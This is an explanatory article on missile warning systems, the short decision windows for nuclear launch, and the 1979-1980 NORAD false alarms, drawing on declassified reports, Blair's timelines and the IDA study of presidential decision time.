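# Short decision windows and tight coupling in military warning systems: how far people can check the machines in time

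## What do warning and response systems do, and where do people check them?

A missile warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects missile launches and reports them to the people who decide how to respond. Its reports of something that looks like an attack are called indications. The system may fail to report a real attack, which is called a miss. Some indications are also false alarms, meaning that no attack is happening, so people check indications before acting on them. They have to finish within the decision window, which is the time left to decide after detection and assessment and before an option is no longer available.

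Strategic missile warning covers long-range missiles aimed at a country's homeland, launched from land (intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs) or from submarines. In the United States, three organisations watch for them. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, assesses whether North America is under attack. Strategic Command in Omaha runs the nuclear forces. The National Military Command Center at the Pentagon monitors the same warnings and sends launch orders. A strategic warning can send bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, and it can lead to a presidential order to use nuclear weapons. The sensors are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which has more than 200 separate systems according to some estimates cited in the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning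 Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025).

Theatre missile warning covers shorter-range missiles fired at troops, bases and allies within one region. Much of what outsiders know about the US version comes from SI 534-16, a partly redacted Strategic Command instruction of September 2011. Hayes (2026) quotes it at length in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* but cautions that newer rules may have replaced it. Under the instruction, Army ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan took data straight from the satellites and passed warnings to local commanders. These warnings mainly help get people under cover, but also help forces attack the launchers or intercept the missiles.

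Air and missile defence systems have weapons as well as sensors. A ground battery or warship tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, its crew or software classifies each one, and the unit fires interceptors at those classified as hostile. A system has a human in the loop if it fires only when a person approves, and a human on the loop if it fires unless a person stops it. Crews can run some air defences in either mode. US nuclear launch has a human in the loop because only the president can order it. The three kinds of system also share equipment. According to the 2011 instruction, the early-warning radars in Greenland, California and Britain both warned of attack on North America and supplied tracks to missile defence.

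### What satellites and radars measure

Infrared satellites detect the intense heat of a rocket's exhaust plume within moments of launch. Their computers compare the plume with recorded plumes from known missiles. A single satellite gives little more than a direction, so the instruction called for "stereo coverage", in which two satellites view the plume from different angles to fix its position in three dimensions. The plume ends when the motor burns out, and the warheads coast without one for most of their flight.

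A radar sends out radio pulses and measures the echoes. It can track a solid object even after its motor has stopped, and calculate from its path where it came from and where it will land. But the object must first rise above the radar's horizon, so radar evidence comes later than satellite evidence. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gave the expected order of detection for a Soviet attack using both submarine missiles and ICBMs. Satellites would detect all the launches first. The Pave Paws coastal radars would then detect the submarine missiles, and the northern radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System would detect the ICBMs several minutes later. One more radar would detect the ICBMs near the end of their flight.

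Dual phenomenology means checking a report with two sensors that rely on different physics. The second sensor can help reveal a false alarm from the first. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket plume, but it returns no missile-like radar echo, and a spent rocket body falling out of orbit may look like a warhead on radar but has no burning motor. The usefulness of the second sensor depends partly on whether it covered the relevant area. The 2011 instruction rated a sensor system "green" when it covered at least 75 percent of the area a threat might come from, so a system rated green could still leave up to a quarter of that area unwatched. Separate satellite sensors detect nuclear explosions, so they can confirm an attack only after a weapon has gone off.

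### From detection to order

The instruction divides the first part of the response to a missile launch from a silo in Russia into three roles, each of which can go wrong in a different way.

Detection is picking out a real event, such as a launch, from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. The sensor system, its operator or both may generate and release the report, so the definition does not guarantee that a person has looked at it first. Discrimination is working out from the missile's heading, location and other characteristics whether it threatens US interests. For example, a Russian test missile that will land in Kamchatka counts as a real event at detection, but discrimination rules it out as an attack. Notification is sending the result to the command centres, by computer link or by voice, with details of who, what, when and where.

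People then assess the warning, and NORAD's commander judges whether North America is under attack. In *Defensive Watch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985), an Air Force officer described the routine, in which NORAD's duty director called sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon opened a conference with the other command posts. Normally nobody took significant action until a second kind of sensor had confirmed the sighting. The officer noted one exception, for "early, substantial single-source evidence", which matters because waiting is most dangerous in a large attack.

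Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep the job of deciding whether an attack was under way separate from the job of responding to it. The 2011 instruction maintained that separation for North America, but if the responsible command could not make the assessment, Strategic Command would. The same command would then judge the warning and operate the nuclear forces.

If the warning still looks credible after assessment, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other advisers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), they describe the possible attack and their assessment of it, and the head of Strategic Command explains the options for retaliation. The president can then launch on warning, which means firing missiles after an attack is detected but before it lands. US officials often call this launch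 under attack, though some writers distinguish the two terms. The alternative, ride-out, is to absorb the attack and then decide on retaliation with the surviving forces, chiefly submarines and any bombers that got away in time.

The choice between riding out an attack and launching on warning also determines how much evidence the president has. After a ride-out, the president knows the attack was real because there have been explosions on the ground. A president who launches on warning has only sensor data, perhaps from just one kind of sensor. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, points out that a president under severe time pressure might order a launch before the ground radars can add any evidence.

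A launch order goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command with codes that identify the president. The officers who receive it confirm that it came from the president. This step does not check whether missiles are on the way, so the president is the last person in the formal chain to judge the warning itself.

### Sensitivity, misses and false alarms

In an invented example, a satellite's software scores every flash of heat from 0 to 100 for how closely it resembles a missile plume, and reports each flash that scores above a cut-off. The sensors pick up 100 attacking missiles and 1,000 harmless flashes. With the cut-off at 80, the software reports 90 of the missiles and 10 of the harmless flashes, so it misses 10 missiles and makes 10 false reports. To reduce the misses, the operators lower the cut-off to 60. The software then reports 99 missiles and 200 harmless flashes, so it misses only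 one missile, but people have to sort out 20 times as many false reports.

Some harmless flashes look more like a missile than the faintest missile does, so no cut-off can prevent both false alarms and missed missiles. Better sensors reduce this overlap, but someone still has to choose the cut-off. Hart and Goldwater described the same balance in the real system, which had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming its operators with irrelevant detections. They called it "a continuing problem".

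The 2011 instruction applies this reasoning to detection, discrimination and notification. The system's performance in each role is tied to its rate of anomalous reports. Commanders can adjust the balance between the two, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Faulty equipment adds errors that changing the cut-off can't prevent, because a computer or a communications link can produce a false report when no sensor has detected anything.

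Theatre warning favours speed over accuracy more than strategic warning does. Theatre missiles arrive so soon that regional commanders adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning, which means they get the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. The Missile Warning Center staff, who decide whether a theatre event is real, hear the first voice report at the same time as the forces in the region. Those forces may already be taking cover while the staff are still working out what the sensor saw. If the report was false, a cancellation message follows. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a report, which guards against accidental release. In a crisis the site commander may reduce that to one.

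For strategic warning, the instruction requires timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous information. Hayes objects that real information is usually degraded, and that a system built to expect unambiguous data will often mislead its users. The instruction's own admission about anomalous reports supports him, at least for the raw indications. A defender of the instruction could answer that the later stages are meant to remove the ambiguity, but that relies heavily on the people who assess the reports.

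### The conferences

In 1980 those people did their work in a series of telephone conferences, which Hart and Goldwater described in the same report. Four command posts took part from the start: NORAD, the Pentagon centre, its alternate in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

| Conference, as of 1980 | Who joined | What moved the event on |
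|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | NORAD's commander judged that a threat to North America was possible |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The threat persisted |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | Nothing further; this was the last conference |

The first conference was for evaluating data and ended as soon as NORAD's commander could say whether there was a threat. In the second, participants could also order preliminary steps to help forces survive, such as getting an airborne command post ready for take-off. As of October 1980, nobody had ever convened the third. In practice, the conferences did not always follow this outline. In June 1980 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference when every command post already believed the data was false,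 to close the matter and make sure everyone knew it.

The exact membership of the conferences remains secret. The emergency procedures of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) listed the participants in each conference, but the government withheld those lists when it released the document. A surviving heading, "CINCNORAD's assessed confidence", refers to the NORAD commander and suggests that the other participants received a report of how confident he was in the warning.

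Later practice is similar, though the conferences have different names. The 2011 instruction mentions a National Event conference and a National Threat conference. Knight-Boyle, who interviewed a former head of Strategic Command and a former Joint Staff official, describes a process in which advisers first try to confirm the warning against any available intelligence. More senior people then join, and someone brings in the president if necessary. When the president wants to discuss strike options, a nuclear decision conference run by the Pentagon centre replaces the emergency conference. Officials can skip steps, and her sources expected the president to be on the line almost at once in a massive surprise attack.

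### What each reviewer can see

Everyone in the warning chain relies on data that a computer has already processed, including the operator at a radar site, who sees a track rather than the missile itself. In 1985, the operator of a Pave Paws radar was given the type of object, its launch time and its predicted time and place of impact, and passed these on with a statement of how much he or she trusted the report.

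In 1980, NORAD received data from every sensor. The other three command posts received satellite and Pave Paws data directly, along with NORAD's analysis of the same submarine-missile data, so their duty officers could compare the two versions. The northern radars that would confirm an ICBM attack reported only to NORAD, and the other posts had to rely on NORAD's processed result for that confirmation. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he had to compare the direct data with NORAD's before alerting them. Until engineers added a display that summer, NORAD's staff could not see what their own equipment was transmitting to the other posts.

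More senior reviewers get more of the evidence second-hand. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs joins after duty officers have formed a view. The president hears an assessment that combines the sensor data, the software's classification and several officers' confidence in both. A military aide beside the president carries a satchel with communications equipment and prepared strike plans, but the president depends on the people in the conference for evidence that an attack is under way.

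## How many minutes does each person have?

The decision window is the missile's flight time minus the time taken by the other steps in the warning and launch process. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast takes about 15 minutes or less. If the president wants to fire U.S. land-based missiles before the attack destroys them, the launch crews need the last several minutes of the flight time.

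### A budget for a Russian attack

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair set out the US response to a Russian missile minute by minute. Blair was a Princeton researcher who co-founded the disarmament group Global Zero, and the timeline is his unofficial reconstruction. The land-based column below uses his steps and his earliest arrival time, 27 minutes after launch. The submarine column is simple arithmetic that keeps his steps and changes only the flight time.

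| | Land-based missile (minutes) | Submarine missile fired from close range (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 27 | 15 |
| Satellite detects the launch | −1 | −1 |
| Warning teams assess it | −3 | −3 |
| Staff connect the president and advisers | −5 | −5 |
| Head of Strategic Command briefs the president | −1 | −1 |
| Pentagon confirms the president's identity | −1 | −1 |
| Pentagon writes and sends the order | −2 | −2 |
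| Launch crews check the order and prepare the missiles | −2 | −2 |
| Silo missiles leave in sequence | −5 | −5 |
| Left for the decision | 7 | −5 |

The president has seven minutes in the land-based case, or ten if the first warheads take 30 minutes to arrive. In the submarine case the other steps take 20 minutes, which is longer than the flight time, so officials would have to shorten or skip some of them even if the president decided instantly.

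The warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command have three minutes, until the fourth minute after launch, to report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. If they report medium or high confidence, staff spend up to five minutes getting the president and advisers on the line. The Pentagon's command center may first ask the defense secretary to approve the call, but can go straight to the White House if the secretary is unavailable. The head of Strategic Command then has about a minute to brief the president on each option and its consequences and make a recommendation.

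The advisers may get no time at all. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), Blair reviewed a decade of exercises and real missile launches by North Korea and other countries. Emergency conferences often began without key advisers because the notification had not reached them in time. Sometimes none of them joined, and the president was alone on the line with the head of Strategic Command. Advisers who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

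The president deliberates from the 10th minute to the 17th. The northern radars pick up the missiles between the 10th and the 15th, so the president may start weighing a response before this second kind of sensor has detected anything. If the radar evidence comes at the 15th minute, the president has two minutes left to use it.

### Why published figures differ

Estimates of how long the president would have to decide differ, even though they concern much the same attack. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis's timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives two to three minutes at best. Blair's 2018 article gives "six minutes or less", after a briefing that may last only 30 seconds. A Global Zero commission said in 2012 that the president would have at most twelve minutes, a figure Brown and Lewis repeat in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*.

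Part of the difference comes from when each count starts. Lewis counts only the time for weighing options, after officials have established that the attack is real. In Blair's timeline, the president has eight minutes from the start of the briefing but only two from the latest radar confirmation, which is close to Lewis's figure.

The estimates also depend on how many missiles must be launched. Blair's timeline allows five minutes for all the silo missiles to leave, whereas Brown and Lewis allow two minutes for the whole process of launching an ICBM. In 2018 Blair wrote that as many as 400 missiles could be in the air less than five minutes after the president's order, but his 2019 timeline allows about ten minutes. The earlier figure would lengthen the decision window from seven minutes to twelve. With five minutes of uncertainty in one step, none of these estimates is accurate to the nearest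 minute.

The time available also depends on the target. Suppose a submarine-launched missile will hit Washington after 15 minutes and no other missile is close behind it. The silos aren't in danger yet, but the president is, so the order has to leave before the missile lands. The crews can carry it out afterwards. On Blair's figures, the president has two minutes to decide. Connecting the president in one minute instead of five would raise that to six, and Knight-Boyle's sources expected the president to be on the line almost immediately in a massive surprise attack.

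### Which options expire

In 2018, Congress ordered a study of ways to give the president more time to decide. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, interviewed 33 current and former officials and other experts, and tested its ideas in a workshop and two tabletop exercises. It reported its findings in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019).

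Chambers and colleagues separate decision windows of hours or days from "highly constrained" windows of minutes. A president might face the longer kind after an enemy had used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, when the United States would want to respond before the enemy struck again. They consider this the most likely case for a prompt nuclear response, but it has no fixed deadline. The shorter kind comes mainly from what they call "employ before destruction", when the United States has warning that some of its nuclear forces are under threat and can't move them to safety, but can still fire them in time.

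Only silo missiles meet all three conditions. Submarines on patrol are hard to find and can take evasive action. Bombers are vulnerable at their bases, particularly because the United States doesn't keep them on daily alert, but with enough warning they can fly somewhere safer without attacking anyone. Neither submarines nor bombers depend on a decision within seven minutes. In Blair's timeline, submarines start launching 35 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first Russian warheads have landed, and bombers start firing cruise missiles or dropping bombs after at least eight hours.

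If Russia attacked only a few missile silos, the United States would still have hundreds of ICBMs as well as its submarines, so Chambers and colleagues see little reason for a president to hurry. They expect strong pressure to decide quickly only in a massive attack that looked likely to destroy most US nuclear forces, and they consider such an attack extremely unlikely.

Command posts are a harder problem because submarines, which can wait for months, still need an order from the president or a successor and a way to receive it. A president who expected to be killed, or expected communications to fail, might feel pressure to give the order immediately. For this reason, the study describes an attack on national leaders as the most worrying threat to decision time. Survivable submarines remove the deadline that the silos create, but this second deadline remains unless the people and communication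 links that command the submarines also survive.

### How policy sets the deadline

Launch on warning became practical partly because missiles became faster to launch. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, the first US ICBMs used liquid fuel and took up to 15 minutes to launch, while the solid-fuelled Minuteman could launch in seconds. If the crews in Blair's timeline needed 15 minutes to prepare their missiles, the steps would no longer fit into a 27-minute flight. Governments still had to choose whether to plan on launching in that time. The National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019) dates launch on warning as a feature of US strategy to the late 1970s. Successive administrations kept it despite criticism from inside the government.

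Official US policy has moved away from depending on launch under attack. In 2013, the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of this option while keeping it available. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* reports that the Biden administration's 2022 policy confirmed that presidents need not rely on it, because US forces can withstand an initial attack.

Blair argued that practice differed from policy. Officers respond to an apparent attack by working through checklists, and everyone expects the president to authorize retaliation. He called this "jamming" the president, and wrote that exercises still included it after Obama's instruction. He also quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said the policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave of attacks but that the military never accepted this in its operations.

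Chambers and colleagues describe some improvement by 2019, with more conversational conference scripts and training scenarios that concentrated less on a large-scale attack. They also object to describing the process as a straight line from warning to launch, since a president can go back and forth between assessing the attack and considering options, and can decide not to launch. They are right that nothing compels a launch, but this doesn't fully answer Blair, who worried about how free a president would feel to wait with several officers on the line and a few minutes left.

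The two sides also weigh the possible mistakes differently. Blair wanted to end launch on warning and eliminate silo missiles because a president might retaliate against a false alarm. Chambers and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it extremely improbable, and they also consider the risk that a president waits too long to prevent further strikes. They want to keep the option of a prompt launch because Russia is less likely to attack the silos if the missiles might be gone when its warheads arrive. Their study relies heavily on unattributed interviews, and they acknowledge that many of its conclusions are subjective.

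### Theatre crews and the rules for releasing a report

Under SI 534-16, which the government released in 2018, theatre crews accept some loss of accuracy to send warnings faster, while strategic warning leaves "little room for error". Each theatre message must include the estimated time to impact and the impact point or area at risk, which people need to take cover. Crews send any refinements later.

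Under the instruction, failing to release a report of a missile that meets the criteria is a "mission failure", but a crew that releases a false report only has to cancel it at once, by message and by voice. This difference makes sense when a false alarm sends troops to a shelter for a few minutes and a miss leaves them in the open. It makes less sense when the people receiving the report can fire weapons, and air-defence crews may have only seconds to decide.

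Hayes stresses that the peacetime requirement of two actions to release a report is different from the two-person rule. One operator can perform both actions, for example by pressing the release button twice, so the requirement doesn't give a second person the chance to disagree. A site commander who drops the second action in a crisis or war saves a little time when it is scarce, but also removes the protection against a slip when a mistaken report could do the most harm.

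Hayes also points out that the theatre ground stations feed warnings directly into the data links of forces in the region, which saves time but creates more places where a mistaken report could influence a decision, including a nuclear one.

### Russia, India and Pakistan, and China

Russia faces a similar problem because US ICBMs can also reach it in less than 30 minutes. Global Zero's *De-Alerting and Stabilizing the World's Nuclear Force Postures* (2015) counted nearly 1,800 warheads ready to launch almost immediately. According to SecurityWeek, half of the US and Russian arsenals were this ready at the time.

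Soviet leaders worried more than American ones about an attack that would kill them before they could respond. Brown and Lewis describe two precautions. Grot was a command post deep inside a granite mountain in the Urals. Perimeter was a semi-automatic system that the Soviet Union deployed in 1985. It used missiles that carried radio equipment instead of warheads and could broadcast the launch order in flight to surviving ICBMs. In principle, a leader who trusts such a system has less reason to launch on warning, because killing the leader no longer prevents retaliation.

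India and Pakistan are much closer together. The flight time of a short-range missile is roughly T = √(2R/g), where R is the range and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This formula ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, and assumes a launch at 45 degrees, the angle that needs the least speed. Islamabad and New Delhi are roughly 700 kilometres apart, which gives a flight time of a little over six minutes. At that point in Blair's timeline, staff would still be trying to get the president on the phone.

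India and Pakistan both have councils that authorize nuclear use. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* reports that a launch order in Pakistan requires consensus among the council's members. It is hard to see how a council could meet, judge a warning and agree within six minutes, but it may not need to if the country plans to retaliate after an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* found that the United States and Russia kept weapons on alert, that Britain and France did so at lower readiness, and that no other nuclear-armed state did. The survey is too old to establish what India and Pakistan do today, but it does show that a country can face very short missile flight times without adopting a policy of launching within them.

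China seems to be moving towards a shorter decision window by choice. The main public source, the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), describes a posture called early-warning counterstrike. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes the report as describing this posture as similar to launch on warning, and as judging that China "probably made progress" towards it in 2024. A summary of the report by the China specialist Erickson (2025) lists an ICBM being detected within 90 seconds and an alert following in three to four minutes. These first steps would therefore take about as long as in Blair's timeline for the United States.

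According to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025), the report also says that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuelled ICBMs, very likely for early-warning counterstrike. These are hedged US judgments about Chinese intentions. If they are correct, China now has the sensors it needs to launch on warning, and fixed missiles that make doing so tempting. It is unclear how long its leaders would have to decide, partly because outsiders know little about who would give the order. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites a 2004 Chinese military text suggesting that the Central Military Commission, or perhaps its chair alone, has that authority.

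### What faster and lower-flying missiles change

A depressed trajectory is lower and flatter than the one that needs the least speed. On the same simple assumptions, a missile fired over 700 kilometres at 20 degrees instead of 45 would arrive in just under four minutes instead of six. It would need about 25 percent more speed, so a given missile can't fly as far this way. A submarine close to the coast can accept the shorter range because its targets are near. The lower path also keeps the missile below a distant radar's horizon for longer, so the radar detects it later.

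Hypersonic weapons and ordinary ICBM warheads both travel at more than five times the speed of sound, so a hypersonic glider needn't arrive any sooner than an ICBM warhead fired over the same distance. But the glider flies lower and can manoeuvre, so ground radars detect it later and computers can't predict its target as reliably from its path. Infrared satellites can still detect the rocket that launches it. Chambers and colleagues cautioned in 2019 that late warning of such weapons, and of advanced cruise missiles, could leave less time to develop a response. They expected the ability to detect and track them to be many years away.

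Cruise missiles may give no warning. Blair thought stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the US coast would probably escape detection throughout their flight. If they hit command posts, leaders would have no time to decide before the first explosions. But neither cruise missiles nor gliders help an attacker find submarines at sea, so US submarines could still retaliate later if someone with the authority to order it survived and could reach them.

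## What happened when US displays showed false attacks in 1979 and 1980?

In November 1979, and again in May and June 1980, NORAD's computers sent other US command posts false reports of Soviet missile attacks. The 1979 alarm began when simulated attack data entered the live warning system. In 1980, a failed circuit put 2s where zeros belonged in NORAD's messages. No sensor had detected a missile in any of these cases, and officers suspected a false alarm almost at once, but they still sent bomber crews to their aircraft three times.

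### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

NORAD was using its main warning computers, the 427M system, to test software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulated missiles, 1,400 of them according to the National Security Archive, somehow reached the ordinary warning displays. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that they appeared at all four command posts, so this did not look like a fault at one site. Officers had to check the sensors. The radar sites had detected no missiles, and the satellites did not confirm any either. The Union of Concerned Scientists says it took six minutes to settle the matter, while the Archive says NORAD took eight minutes to reach its conclusion.

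Meanwhile, missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. NORAD launched ten fighters. The airborne command post that was meant to carry the president in a nuclear war took off from Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, without the president or the defense secretary. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm.

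The evidence does not settle whether a technician caused the false alarm by mistakenly loading a training tape, which is the popular version of the story and the one Wright repeats. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, traces this version to press reports based on Pentagon briefings and calls it a distortion. The State Department told NATO allies that the system had mistakenly transmitted part of a test tape and that no operator was at fault. But NORAD could not reproduce the failure, and in March 1980 its commander, General Hartinger, still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

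NORAD was running tests on the same computers that warned of real attacks. Its officers had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for "lack of funds". After the 1979 false alarm, the government spent $16 million on a separate test facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. The facility began operating on 29 September 1980, after that summer's false alarms.

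### The failed circuit of May and June 1980

NORAD constantly sent a message to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A minicomputer called a multiplexer put the data into this format. When one of its circuits began to fail, the multiplexer replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so "000" could become "002" or "200", and different command posts could receive different numbers.

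The fault first appeared on 28 May and lasted six seconds. The display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern radars, and the alternate command post in Maryland showed a different number. The displays at NORAD and the Pentagon stayed normal. Nobody raised the alert, and NORAD began looking for the cause.

The 3 June alarm lasted about half an hour. The timeline below combines Hart and Goldwater's account with Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memorandum to President Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980) and a NORAD talking paper (Budura, *3/6 June False Indications*, 1980).

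| Minutes after the first false display (about 2:26 a.m. in Washington) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display showed two submarine missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. |
| Under 2 | SAC ordered its alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. |
| 6 | SAC's display, which had cleared, showed 2,020 ICBMs. |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles, and the duty officer opened a missile display conference. Shortly afterwards 220 ICBMs appeared, all listed as having already landed. |
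| About 25 | The duty officer called a threat assessment conference. |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ended. |
| 33 | SAC ended its alert. |

### Why the officers doubted their displays

A cross-check is clean when the second source could have detected the attack and plainly confirms or contradicts the report. On 3 June the command posts had such a source in their direct feeds from the satellites and the Pave Paws radars. These feeds bypassed the faulty minicomputer, so its fault could not corrupt them. They appeared on the same boards as NORAD's counts, so an officer could see hundreds of missiles in the counts and no detections in the direct data. Brown told Carter that this was why the duty officers had realised from the beginning that the alarm was probably false.

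The false data was also implausible in itself. SAC and the Pentagon saw different numbers at different times, and the numbers did not follow the order in which a real attack would appear. The 220 ICBMs had supposedly landed, but no one had reported an explosion.

NORAD's own screen never showed the false missiles because its data bypassed the minicomputer. When SAC telephoned on 3 June, NORAD's staff could correctly answer that they had no sign of a launch. But they had no display of their outgoing messages, so they could not see that NORAD itself was sending the false report. The command posts spent much of the half hour trying to find the source. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" even after everyone had decided the data was wrong.

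### What happened anyway

SAC had crews start their engines before the doubts were resolved. This was its practice even when it knew the data was ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would have only a few minutes to escape a real attack. The crews shut down their engines once the display cleared but stayed in the aircraft. No SAC aircraft taxied or took off. Hart and Goldwater called the engine start, which was easy to reverse, "a prudent step".

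The threat assessment conference is harder to defend. The senators wrote that the Pentagon's duty officer called it to close the matter, while Brown told Carter only that the officer had upgraded the earlier conference after the ICBMs appeared. Pacific Command's procedures required it to ready its airborne command post whenever such a conference began. The aircraft took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive. The national airborne command post at Andrews taxied into position but did not take off. Budura recorded a human error during the conference, when Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine missiles.

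### The repair that failed, and the ones that followed

After 3 June, NORAD installed an automatic interrupt that was supposed to detect the error and block the false data. NORAD then ran the computers in the same configuration as before to find the faulty part. The error came back on the afternoon of 6 June, and the interrupt did not catch it. This was the second time in seven months that work on the live system had sent a false attack to the command posts. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, and its crews started their engines again.

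People handled the 6 June alarm faster. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the data, and SAC's alert ended after 17 minutes. The alarm probably did not lead to a threat assessment conference, although GAO lists one for that date. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written the same day, records that the incident stayed below that level, and neither Brown nor the senators mention such a conference.

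NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. The backup avoided the faulty minicomputer but lacked some displays that officers used to assess an attack in detail. The command posts also kept a voice line open between them to identify false displays quickly.

Engineers made several more lasting changes:

- The line-check message no longer looked like an attack warning with zeros in it. It now reported only the condition of the line.
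- NORAD gained a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded whenever it sent a real missile warning.
- New software traced each message through its preparation and compared what came out with what had gone in. An error-detecting code let the equipment check that a message had not changed on the way.

These changes protect against more than one bad chip, which is useful because the diagnosis was not quite certain. Several laboratories ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins as the cause. Investigators still blamed the 46-cent chip, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests. GAO emphasised the weak software checks on outgoing messages, which had let the chip's errors through.

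Other repairs changed procedures. According to Budura, SAC would no longer raise its readiness until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in the warning, or until SAC had supporting data directly from the sensors. GAO added that NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning message. Both rules made a needless alert less likely, but they also added a step before SAC could protect its bombers, which it had wanted to do within two minutes.

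### How often the conferences met

Serious alarms were rare compared with the daily work of sorting detections. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979, about four a day, and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, about twelve a day. All of these followed a physical event that a sensor had picked up, or a change in the sensors themselves. Officers held another 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980, to evaluate possible threats to North America. Separately, faulty computers and communications equipment sent out false information. NORAD's spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

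Over those eighteen months there were four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference. Two were held on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980. The other two followed a falling rocket body on 3 October 1979 and a Soviet training launch on 15 March 1980.

A longer series comes from Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis that used NORAD's figures.

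| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The number of conferences on possible threats grew almost sixfold in six years. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and a change in the Joint Chiefs' criteria for calling a conference. She disagreed with some writers who took the increase as a sign that the system was becoming more dangerous.

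The zeros in the last column need the same caution. Marsh wrote that no false alarms had occurred since 1980, but also that the procedure had changed. If a sensor site did not confirm a threat, NORAD's commander would now probably look for a fault before calling a threat assessment conference. This could prevent conferences like one in 1978. Odom (1978) told his superior at the White House, in *Daily Report Item*, that a computer mistake in a radar system had set it off and that it was over in seven minutes. An attack had seemed very unlikely from the beginning, because that radar was among the last that should have detected one.

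Fewer conferences therefore do not prove there were fewer faults. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), a summary of testimony given six months after Marsh's thesis, stated that "the false events have not stopped". GAO may have been counting smaller errors than Marsh, so both statements could be true.

### How dangerous were the alarms?

Hart and Goldwater rejected any suggestion that the June alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. In their view "the total system worked properly", because people recognised the machine's errors and did nothing irrevocable. Brown shared their confidence in the people, and assured Carter that the United States would not take offensive action on false information. But in the Department of Defense memorandum he called the situation "very serious" and wrote that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer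 system".

Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. The senators doubted whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that arrived just after a burst of false data, while everyone was looking for a fault.

The senators have the better evidence about June 1980 itself. The sensors showed no attack, the president did not join a conference, and the bombers stayed on the ground. It is less clear how well the same officers would have done in worse conditions. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that a false alarm could have been far more dangerous if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Such a test was plausible, since the training launch less than three months earlier had caused a conference. With real missiles in the air, the officers could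 not have dismissed the display on the grounds that the sensors showed nothing. Sagan also accused defense officials of blaming cheap chips and careless individuals for problems in the design of the command system.

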